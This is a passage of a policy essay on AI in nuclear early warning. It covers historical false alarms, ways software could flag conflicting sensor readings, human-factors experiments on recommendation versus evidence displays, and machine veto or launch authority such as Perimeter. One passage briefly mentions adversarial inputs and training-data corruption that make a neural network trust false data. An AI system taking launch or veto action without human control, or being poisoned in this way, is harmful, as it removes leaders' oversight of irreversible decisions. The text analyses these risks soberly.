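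Software with the data available in 1983 could have checked the sun's position as well as the number of missiles. From the satellite's viewpoint, the sun lay directly behind the missile field. The satellite's designers had no reason to program that check, because they had chosen a low viewing angle to suppress sunlight and had not expected it to produce mirror-like reflections. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle. Clouds could not reflect sunlight into both satellites at once, so the second satellite provided the comparison between sensors that Petrov had lacked.

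In the Norwegian case, the radar correctly detected a rocket. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains that it resembled an American Trident submarine missile on Russian radar. Russian planners had considered that the United States might begin an attack by exploding a single warhead at high altitude to blind their radars. Petrov's reasoning about numbers would not have helped, because such an attack would begin with one missile. Satellites still watched America's land-based missiles, according to the Nuclear Museum, and could have shown that none had been launched. That would not have ruled out a blinding attack, because those launches would come later.

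Two other facts did not fit an attack. The rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia, and officers at the warning station soon recognised that it posed no danger. Norway had also notified foreign governments of the launch, giving the site at Andøya, a period from 15 January to 10 February, and the areas where the rocket's stages would fall. The notice apparently never reached the radar operators. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of how far the alarm went. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and plausible that officials staged the scene the next day.

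Software with access to the notice could have compared it with the track, but it would have had to allow for some difference in location. Wright describes a launch from the Norwegian Sea, whereas Andøya's launch site is on land. If the radar also placed the launch at sea, a search for an exact match would have failed. A match would not have proved the rocket harmless, since a submarine could have fired from nearby during the announced period. Careful software would have reported only that the system had classified the track as a submarine-launched missile and that Norway had announced a research rocket from the same area.

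### Fixed rules and equipment checks

The simplest method is a rule that programmers write in advance. To compare a satellite with a radar, the software starts with the launch position and time that the satellite reports. It calculates when a missile on any plausible course would rise above the radar's horizon, then confirms that the radar covers that part of the sky and has passed its self-test. If the radar still has no track after that time, plus an allowance for error, the software issues a flag that names both readings.

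NORAD added several rules after June 1980. One program traced each outgoing message through its preparation and compared the result with the original data. NORAD also strengthened its error-checking codes. The sender calculates such a code, a short number, from the contents of a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the message changed on the way. The code catches only errors that occur after the sender calculates it. If a faulty chip inserts a 2 before then, the code will match the corrupted message, and only a comparison with the original data will reveal the change.

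Rules are fast, and an officer can see exactly why one produced a flag, but programmers have to anticipate the failure. After the fault on 3 June, NORAD installed a program to recognise a repeat. According to the Department of Defense memorandum to Carter, the program did not immediately identify the fault when the same component failed again on 6 June. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out more generally that rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee.

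Anomaly detection relies on a record of normal behaviour. Software might log the electronic noise in a radar receiver for months, calculate its average and standard deviation (a measure of spread), and report any reading far outside the usual range. For example, if the average were 40 units and the standard deviation were 2, a reading of 52 would be six standard deviations above the average. Machine learning can extend this to hundreds of measurements and find unusual combinations even when each measurement is normal on its own.

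An odd reading counts as a contradiction only when the software pairs it with the report it puts in doubt, as in "Radar B reports three tracks. Its receiver noise has been six standard deviations above normal since 03:05."

This method depends on good records, which NORAD lacked in 1980. On 28 May, six days before the first June alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a backup command post's display showed 9,000 for about as long. The officers took no alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that random equipment failures might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June. Software would have had almost no past failures to learn from but plenty of normal messages, and a count that jumped from zero to thousands and back within seconds would have stood out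 against those.

### Measuring conflict with probabilities

A fixed rule checks whether readings match. A probability model can also measure how strongly they conflict. It starts with the prior, which is the probability of an attack before any reading, and updates it with each reading using Bayes' rule, as the 67% example did with odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. A satellite gives an alarm in 95% of attacks and in 1% of cases without an attack. A radar shows no track in 5% of attacks and in 99% of cases without an attack. Whether or not there is an attack, an error by one sensor does not make an error by the other more likely. The prior probability of an attack is 10%, as it might be in a severe crisis.

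If 1,000 of 10,000 such situations are attacks, the satellite gives an alarm in 950 of the attacks and in 90 of the other cases, so after an alarm the probability of attack is 950 out of 1,040, or 91%. The radar then shows no track in about 47.5 of those 950 attacks and about 89 of the 90 false alarms. With an alarm but no radar track, the probability of attack falls to 47.5 out of about 137, or 35%.

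A conflict measure asks a different question: do these readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated? Call the alarm *a* and the radar's silence *b*. The measure is

log₂[P(*a*)P(*b*) / P(*a*,*b*)]

where P(*a*) and P(*b*) are the probabilities of the separate readings, and P(*a*,*b*) is the probability of getting both. Here P(*a*) is 10.4% and P(*b*) is 89.6%. If the readings were unrelated, they would occur together 9.3% of the time. They actually do so about 1.4% of the time, which is nearly seven times less often, and the measure is about 2.8 bits. A result of zero would mean that the readings were unrelated. A negative result means that they support each other, as an alarm and a radar track do, at about −3.1 bits.

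Now suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000, which might suit an ordinary day. The sensors give the same readings, but the conflict measure falls to about 0.01 bits. At this prior, almost every alarm is false, and a radar with nothing to detect is almost always silent, so a false alarm explains both readings. Engineers should still find out why the satellite gave the alarm, but the radar's silence needs no separate explanation.

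The low prior is realistic in peacetime. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that American command posts held between January 1979 and June 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. A tool using this measure would therefore raise no flag during most false alarms. If someone raised the prior in a crisis, the same readings would produce a flag. The choice of prior would control the tool's sensitivity, but the flags would not show which prior was used.

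Designers could avoid relying on the prior by asking how likely the two readings are together under each explanation. An attack would produce an alarm and a silent radar 4.75% of the time. Without an attack, the combination would occur 0.99% of the time. An attack would produce both an alarm and a track about 90% of the time. A tool could flag any combination that had less than a 5% chance under every explanation. It would flag the conflict at either prior, but it would also raise many more flags. It should not display the 4.75% and 0.99% side by side, because the officer would see from their ratio that the readings favour an attack by nearly five to one.

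Both methods depend on timing. Before missiles could be in the radar's view, the radar would be silent 99% of the time with or without an attack. The probability of attack would stay at 91%, and the conflict measure would be zero. Software that applied the 5% figure too early would report a false conflict, as it could have done in Petrov's case. The software therefore has to update the expected readings minute by minute as the supposed missiles travel.

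### Comparing written reports

Much of the information in a crisis arrives as text: intelligence reports, logs, plans and diplomatic notices. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can compare passages that use different words for the same thing. A tool would first extract claims from each report, with their sources, places and times. It would convert the times to a single time zone and select claims that seem to concern the same event. This selection limits the number of comparisons, since 1,000 reports form 499,500 possible pairs. A language model would judge whether each selected pair agreed, conflicted or was unrelated, and the tool would show the officer the conflicting passages.

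Published accounts of the false alarms would make a good test. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in a memoir that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* has that day's alarm starting shortly before 9 a.m., which would be hours after the call. Podvig connects the call with the alarm of 3 June 1980, which did begin in the middle of the night in Washington. A language model could flag the contradiction, but only if it identified the accounts as describing the same event and ruled out time zones as the explanation.

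Other differences are less serious. Brown wrote that officers had judged the 1979 attack warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Both could be right if Brown was timing the officers' conclusion and the foundation was timing NORAD's formal assessment. A tool that flagged every pair of different numbers would produce many notices like this.

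*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested language models on sets of ordinary retrieved documents. The models detected contradictions between two documents most accurately. Conditional contradictions, where two documents conflict only in light of a third, were harder to detect, and contradictions within a single document were generally the hardest. Most models also did slightly worse as the conflicting passages grew longer.

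This order of difficulty suits a tool that compares separate intelligence reports. It is less encouraging for checking a long plan, where the ninth step might violate an assumption on the first page. Designers might do better by splitting the plan into separate steps and comparing those. Conditional contradictions matter too, because a satellite report and a radar log may conflict only once a third document shows that the radar covered the right part of the sky. The larger models in the test, Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of Llama, date from 2024 and are far behind the models of 2026. Which types of contradiction they found harder may therefore be more informative than their error rates.

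*CLASH* (2026) uses a two-stage method to find contradictions across collections of policy documents. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) focuses on finding the evidence for an inconsistency and measuring how well a model does so. A flag-only tool needs to quote the right passages because an officer has to check them, and the wrong ones would waste the officer's time even if the conflict were real. Warning messages are terser than policy documents, and officers write them under pressure, so good results on policy documents may not carry over.

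### Failures that leave no contradiction

All these methods look for disagreement, so they can miss errors that make the evidence agree. In the invented example, independent failures would make the satellite and the radar both give a false report in 1 in 10,000 cases without an attack. Suppose that a shared fault, such as a corrupted clock or power supply, also made both fail together in 1 in 1,000 cases. False agreement would become about eleven times as common. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the chance of attack given an alarm and a radar track would be about 8%, but a calculation that assumed independent failures would put it at 47%. A flag-only tool would not flag the error because the two reports agree.

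Several reports can also repeat the same false data. On 6 June 1980, the faulty chip caused displays to show 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the backup command post. These differences helped reveal the fault. If the chip had inserted the same digits into every message, the three displays would have agreed, and officers might have taken them as three confirmations. Software can guard against this by tracing each reading to its origin and counting displays that share a source as one. The same problem arises when two intelligence agencies rely on one informant, and it is harder to detect if their summaries leave out the source.

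An enemy might deliberately create false agreement between sources. Horowitz and colleagues describe inputs that can make a neural network misidentify false data with high confidence, and ways of corrupting training data so that a system learns the wrong thing. A forger who knew which sources a tool compared would have to make the deception consistent across all of them, which would be harder with each additional independent source.

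The enemy could also create contradictions around a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers of 1980 could have dealt with an attack that began with stray and erroneous data. A tool that accurately reported each contradiction could add to the confusion the enemy intended.

Unfamiliar events cause a different kind of failure. Before 1995, Norway had launched more than 600 rockets from Andøya, but none as large as the one that alarmed the Russians. An anomaly detector could have flagged the new rocket as unusual, but a Trident missile would have been unusual too, so the flag would not have helped the Russians tell them apart. A probability model has a similar limit, because it can compare only the explanations its designers include. The Soviet designers had not thought of sunlight reflecting off clouds, so a model built on their knowledge would have left that explanation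 out.

Sensors can agree because they have detected real missiles, even when nobody is attacking. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet exercise included the launch of four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. According to the GAO report, one appeared to be on a path that could end in the United States, and NORAD's warning process escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference. More accurate detection would only have confirmed that the missiles existed. A tool could have flagged a conflict only by comparing the track with information about Soviet exercises, and that information might have been incomplete or out of date.

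## The case for withholding recommendations

Two arguments support the rule that an AI system in a warning process should not give advice. The first is that advice depends on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and that judgement belongs to the leader. The second is that wrong advice does more harm than wrong information. A little algebra is enough to test the first argument, but the second depends on experiments with conflicting results.

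### What a recommendation has to weigh

The argument from values has four steps.

1. To recommend an action, a system must compare the outcomes of the actions open to the leader.
2. Evidence bears on how likely each outcome is, but it cannot settle how bad the outcome would be.
3. Leaders can reasonably disagree about how bad the outcomes of a nuclear decision would be.
4. A system that recommends therefore takes a side in that disagreement, while a system that reports a mismatch between two sensors mainly needs a model of how the sensors behave.

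A standard rule from decision theory shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose a leader must either retaliate now or hold back, and the probability that the attack is real is *p*. Let *F* be the loss from retaliating against a false alarm, and *M* the loss from failing to respond to a real attack, each measured against the result of the right choice. Retaliating is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding back is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pM*. Retaliating has the smaller expected loss when

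(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the threshold for responding, and it depends only on the ratio of *F* to *M*, so the units do not matter. In the earlier invented example, a satellite alarm during a severe crisis put the probability of attack at 91%. Two leaders who both accept that figure can still need opposite advice if one has a threshold above 91% and the other has one below it.

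| | *F* | *M* | Threshold | Advice at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 100 | 5 | 95% | Hold back |
| Leader B | 100 | 100 | 50% | Retaliate |

A smaller difference between the leaders would also lead to different advice. At 91%, the advice changes where *F* is about ten times *M*, so a leader who thought a mistaken retaliation nine times as bad as a missed attack should retaliate, while one who thought it twelve times as bad should hold back.

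*M* depends partly on military facts and partly on values. A state with secure submarines, for example, loses less by waiting than one that relies on missiles in silos. One leader might believe that retaliation saves nobody once an attack has begun, which would make *M* close to zero and the threshold close to 100%. Another might believe that retaliation would destroy enemy missiles not yet fired, or that failing to retaliate would invite later attacks on other countries.

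Each action also has its own threshold. If the alarm is false, dispersing bombers does much less harm than retaliating. With *F* at 1 and *M* at 5, the threshold for dispersal is 17%. Software that ranked actions would need a pair of losses for each one, and the loss for dispersal would have to include the chance that the enemy mistook it for preparation to attack.

A government could reply that it will choose *F* and *M* itself, in peacetime, after proper debate, and that software would then apply those values, perhaps more consistently than a frightened person could. This is a good reply for routine decisions, but it works less well here because the losses depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance, such as which forces would survive this particular attack and how many people live near the targets. A new leader would also inherit a predecessor's ratio, hidden behind the word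 "retaliate" on a screen. Designers could display the ratio instead: "Hold back if a mistaken retaliation would be more than ten times as bad as a missed attack." That wording is not a recommendation, but anyone can convert it back into a 91% probability of attack, which a flag-only tool may not report.

A more troubling objection is that flagging involves values too. Let *C* be the harm from a needless flag, *D* the harm from a missed contradiction, and *q* the probability that a mismatch comes from a real error. By the same algebra, the tool should flag when *q* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *D*). If missing an error is 99 times as bad as interrupting an officer for nothing, the tool should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being an error, but someone has to choose that ratio. Philosophers of science call the general problem inductive risk. How much evidence is enough always depends partly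 on how bad a mistake would be.

The objection is correct, which is why the fourth step is limited to the claim that flagging *mainly* needs a model of the evidence. The value judgement in a flag is smaller than the one in a recommendation and easier to supervise. Engineers can run different settings on old logs and count the needless flags. Leader A and Leader B would also both want to know that a satellite and a radar disagree. This reply fails if the tool checks only the evidence of an attack, because that choice would favour Leader A.

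Recommendations can also change how much evidence a person requires before saying "yes". Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured this threshold with signal detection theory, which separates it from how well people tell two situations apart. They asked 290 people in the UK whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

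Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the amount of evidence people required did. The unaided group scored about 1.16 on this measure. A recommendation alone lowered the score by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The group that saw only evidence scored 0.09 lower than the unaided group, a difference small enough to be chance. People who knew more about the task judged the puzzles better, but their thresholds for evidence were no steadier.

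In a warning centre, a shift like this would mean that people accepted weaker evidence of an attack without anyone deciding that they should. The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the shift came from the recommendation, because the evidence-only group's score also fell slightly and the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is not large compared with the uncertainty in each figure. The AI's answers were the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether an adviser that usually said "false alarm" would raise people's thresholds instead.

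### Wrong advice and wrong information

The argument from error rests on three premises. The first two are that any AI system will sometimes be wrong and that people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes. The third is that a person given only information must still work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the information does not fit, whereas a person given an instruction can skip that work. If all three hold, an error is more likely to lead to a wrong action when the machine presents it as advice.

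Display researchers have tested the third premise since at least 1990. They distinguish a status display, which shows the situation, from a command display, which shows the user what to do. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that checking a command is awkward because the user has to reason backwards from the commanded response to the situation that would justify it. In an early air-defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave some people status information about a target and others a recommendation. According to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, unreliable automation harmed the second group's performance more.

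Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots dealing with ice on the wing or tail. The two need different responses, and a pilot may have to tell them apart by the feel of the aircraft. The researchers put 27 pilots through 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response. Pilots did better with an accurate display of either kind than with no aid. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, pilots did worse with an inaccurate display than with no aid, mainly because they followed the display even when it contradicted what they could feel. Performance suffered more with the command display, and more still when the icing was unfamiliar.

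Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task. They compared an aid that supplied information with aids that gave three levels of help with the decision. All the aids improved performance when they were accurate. When they were wrong, people made less accurate decisions than they did without an aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid named a single best choice.

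Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) found a larger gap with fewer participants in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*. Eight helicopter pilots flew around bad weather in a simulator with three different displays. A basic display showed the helicopter, its targets and the weather. An advisory display added a suggested route, and a third display showed which routes were possible without choosing one. The team created two situations that the software could not handle. In one, the best route ran between two storms, but the software could plan only one turn per leg, so it led pilots around both. In the other, the software did not detect a new storm.

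Pilots chose the best route in 6 of these 16 situations with the advisory display, and in 14 with each of the other displays. Most of the difference came from the gap between the storms, which only two of the eight pilots found with the advisory display, while all eight found it with the basic one. Pilots still liked the advisory display best, even when they could see that its advice was wrong. The result is evidence against giving advice, but it does not show that extra information helps, because pilots did as well with the basic display as with the one that showed all the possible routes.

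The main result on the other side comes from Manzey and colleagues' own experiment. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves and sensors occasionally failed. One group of 14 had no aid. A second received an automatic diagnosis of each fault, a third received the diagnosis and a list of actions, and a fourth had an aid that would carry out the repair once the student confirmed it. After a long run of correct diagnoses, all three aids gave the same wrong one. The students knew that the aids could fail and had been told to check them.

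Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed that fault correctly. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 who saw only a diagnosis, 7 of the 14 who also saw recommended actions, and 5 of the 14 whose aid could make the repair. These differences could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage from showing only a diagnosis, but the results show no sign of one. Checking did not reliably protect the students either. Of the 18 who were misled, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it, and Manzey and colleagues suspect that they looked without taking in what they saw.

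This result may differ from that of the icing study because the two studies counted different things as information. In the life-support simulation, a diagnosis almost determined the repair, so students had little left to decide even without a list of actions. "Tailplane icing" and "attack assessed as real" are also conclusions, and a person trained to respond to them may do so without further thought. A ban on recommendations therefore achieves less if the machine can still give a diagnosis. A flag-only tool has to withhold the diagnosis as well, but none of these experiments included a display that named only the conflicting readings.

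### TADMUS, a display that listed evidence for and against

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. The year before, the captain of the frigate Stark had judged an approaching Iraqi jet harmless and held fire, and the jet's missiles killed many of his crew. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names the two incidents as the reason the US Navy began its research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

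The programme built a display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons, and designed it to leave as much of the decision as possible to them. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so that nobody had to remember whether it had been climbing or descending. Another, called Basis for Assessment, listed the evidence that an aircraft was a threat, the evidence that it was not, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe either. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, which the captain could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

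This panel came close to flagging because it showed the decision-maker conflicting evidence. The display as a whole went beyond flagging. It also assessed whether an aircraft was a threat, and its response manager panel showed which planned actions were due and the earliest and latest times to take them.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams. Each team ran two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added. The scenarios contained many aircraft whose intentions were unclear. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not at the end, when the threats were perhaps already obvious. They were also more likely to take timely defensive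 action against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or point their fire-control radars at more aircraft, steps that could have provoked an innocent pilot.

These results show that a display built mainly around evidence can help experts under severe time pressure. The team lacked the resources to test each panel alone, so the results do not separate the effect of evidence from that of advice. Officers rated Basis for Assessment highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but they spent more time on the response manager. The evaluation measured awareness, communication and tactical actions, so it cannot show whether the display would have prevented another mistaken shootdown like the one by the Vincennes.

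Later work on the same panel found two weaknesses. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, report that experienced Navy personnel considered the panel's method of ranking threats too simple. Their studies of how air-defence crews judge aircraft also found that people tended to decide early what kind of aircraft they were seeing and fit conflicting data into that view. They explained away unexpected data in about 36% of the cases where it appeared, and the studies found no sign that they switched to a different view.

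### Experiments with newer AI

Recent experiments replace the simulated aids with AI models that search, reason and explain their answers. In the most relevant one, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI checked the same sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an average human rating. On the 280 sentences where the second AI was least confident, however, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

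The researchers then gave people ten different kinds of help with those 280 sentences. When the help included the AI's verdict, its explanation and its confidence, people relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people only evidence for the rest produced 91.3% accuracy overall, better than the AI alone. The advantage faded as people gained practice. The evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer made their judgements worse.

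This supports withholding verdicts in the uncertain cases, where a nuclear warning is most likely to need human judgement. It also depends on letting the AI decide about 85% of the cases alone, which the researchers could justify because they had correct answers to check its confidence against. A warning centre has no such answers for nuclear attacks.

Other recent results favour giving people the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's two leading answers got 60.9% of questions right where the AI was correct, up from 43.5% without help. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that could be due to chance. The study treats this pattern as overreliance. Even so, seeing the two answers helped people considerably where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong, which is the opposite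 of what one would expect from the argument from error. A second method, delegating parts of the task to the AI, did not help people on either set of questions.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better copying it than relying on their own judgement. If an AI adviser were that much better than a president, withholding its advice would lead to worse decisions.

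*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues that compared recommendations, a balanced list of evidence, and an AI that argued against whatever the user preferred. Each format had advantages and disadvantages.

### When advice helps

Advice can improve overall results even when people follow bad advice. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task with 100 events. Half had an automated monitor that told them what to do. It gave a wrong instruction six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their gauges were always right. It also failed to mention six events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. Yet students with the monitor responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students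 without it.

With the monitor, the students got about eleven more responses right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer right on the twelve events where it failed. They would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those twelve mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary event.

Manzey and colleagues' results allow a similar estimate of how reliable advice has to be. With correct diagnoses, aided students identified nearly 100% of faults, compared with 91% for unaided students, a gain of about 9 percentage points. When the diagnosis was wrong, the rate was 50% for the group given recommended actions, compared with 93% without aid, a loss of about 43 points. Gains and losses balance when the aid is right 83% of the time. If a mistake caused by wrong advice mattered ten times as much as one prevented by correct advice, the aid would have to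 be right 98% of the time. These are rough figures from one small experiment, and people become warier after they have seen an aid fail, but they show that the argument from error applies to unreliable or untested advice and weakens as advice gets better. The argument from values does not weaken, because a perfect estimate of *p* would still leave Leader A and Leader B with different thresholds.

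### Whether a leader with ten minutes needs advice

The best practical argument for recommendations is that a leader may not have time to decide without them. An AI can list and compare options in seconds, while a president who has never faced a nuclear warning might spend several minutes just working out what they are.

Benk and Miller's figures support part of this. People given a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per judgement, and people given only evidence took 48.5 seconds. Withholding the recommendation would therefore add about 20 seconds to a single judgement and about four minutes to twelve in a row, out of the ten minutes that an American president might have.

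Giving people information instead of recommendations does not always slow their decisions. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested 32 professional pilots who had to decide where to divert a flight. Some received recommendations, some a steady supply of relevant information, some both, and some no AI support. According to the summary in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), pilots given continuous information relied less on faulty output and took about as long to decide as pilots given recommendations. They had been following the situation before they needed to choose. Pilots who received both decided faster, so adding recommendations still saved time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) proposes a similar role for AI in emergency medicine, where software could combine information quickly without telling doctors what to do.

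The studies behind TADMUS suggest that choosing an action is often quick. Experienced naval officers spent their effort on recognising the situation, then almost always selected a tactic they already knew from the rules of engagement. Only about 6% of their choices required a new strategy. For such officers, help with the assessment is more useful than a list of options. But a president may have sat through only one briefing, whereas these officers had trained for years on similar cases.

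That president does need options, but an AI does not have to produce them during the crisis. Military planners can write them in peacetime, when people have weeks to argue about them, and a flag-only tool can check the plans for contradictions. The head of STRATCOM and the President's advisers can recommend an option on the emergency call. The rule does not restrict human advice, and a human adviser can explain which losses he or she has in mind and answer for them afterwards. The rule becomes a disadvantage if an attack falls outside every plan or the advisers cannot be reached. An AI might then produce a useful option that no person had prepared, and a government that follows the rule accepts that the president will not see it.

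### From pilots and students to presidents

The experiments apply only partly to nuclear decisions. The finding most likely to hold is that experts can make errors by following a machine, which happened with pilots as well as students. The icing study gives some reason to expect this problem to be worse in a nuclear crisis, since command displays harmed performance most in unfamiliar conditions and no living leader has faced a nuclear attack.

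The size of the effect may not carry over to nuclear decisions. Most participants worked alone on short tasks with known answers, and no lives depended on the results. Fear might make a president cling to advice or distrust it. A nuclear warning conference involves several people, so one of them might catch an error that a lone pilot would miss, or they might all defer to the same screen.

The reliability of the machines in these experiments is even harder to apply to a nuclear adviser. Skitka chose how often the monitor would fail, and Manzey and colleagues chose when their aids would fail. A nuclear adviser's failure rate is unknown. Developers could test an adviser on records of false alarms and on simulated attacks, but the simulations would rely on assumptions about how an enemy would behave. An adviser could therefore score 98% on the simulations and still be wrong about the first real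 attack.

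## The case for withholding veto and launch authority

A leader can reject a machine's advice, but a machine's launch or veto takes effect whether or not the leader agrees. A machine with launch authority could start a nuclear war by mistake, and one with a veto could stop a state from retaliating. An enemy that expected the veto to block retaliation might be more willing to attack.

### Why a state might let a machine launch

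Deterrence works only if a potential attacker expects retaliation. An attacker that could kill a country's leaders and cut their communications in the first few minutes might hope that nobody would be left to order a response. A machine that could launch by itself would take away that hope.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, quotes their suggestion of an AI system "with predetermined response decisions, that detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". Opponents of automated launch also worry that leaders have less time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional decision window at 15 to 30 minutes and warns that hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors,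 reduce it to less than ten.

The nearest real example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone activated it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

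On this account, people decided whether to activate the system and whether to launch, while the machine determined only who held the authority. That makes Perimeter a weaker precedent for automatic launch than its nickname suggests.

Waiting for an explosion also protected Perimeter against the most familiar kind of false alarm. No nuclear weapon exploded on American or Soviet soil during the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so none of them would have met its conditions. A system meant to cope with shrinking decision times has to act on warning, before any explosion, so an error in the warning sensors can cause a launch.

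Automation might also make threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small piece of territory may convince nobody, because carrying out the threat would invite annihilation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare such a contest to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. A computer programmed to launch when an enemy crosses a line could have the same effect, since the consequences of a nuclear war would not affect its decision unless its programmers included them.

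### Experiments on automated threats

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

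In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should help to cross it.

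In the first experiment, each member of the public read one version of the threat. The second experiment dropped the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which left a human override possible. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, with this softer wording. The table compares answers about the automated threat with those about the threat that Putin controlled.

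| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

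In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled it. Still, 42% to 47% of each group supported crossing it.

The MPs' answers fit the steering-wheel theory poorly. Automation made them more willing to back down, but it didn't make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. In either case, automation would have influenced the MPs for some reason other than making the threat to launch more credible.

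Much of the effect on MPs came from making the threat explicit. After first reading a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% on average. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised that to 38.5%, and automation added almost nothing. On a seven-point scale, the explicit threat raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points, and automation raised it by another 0.18.

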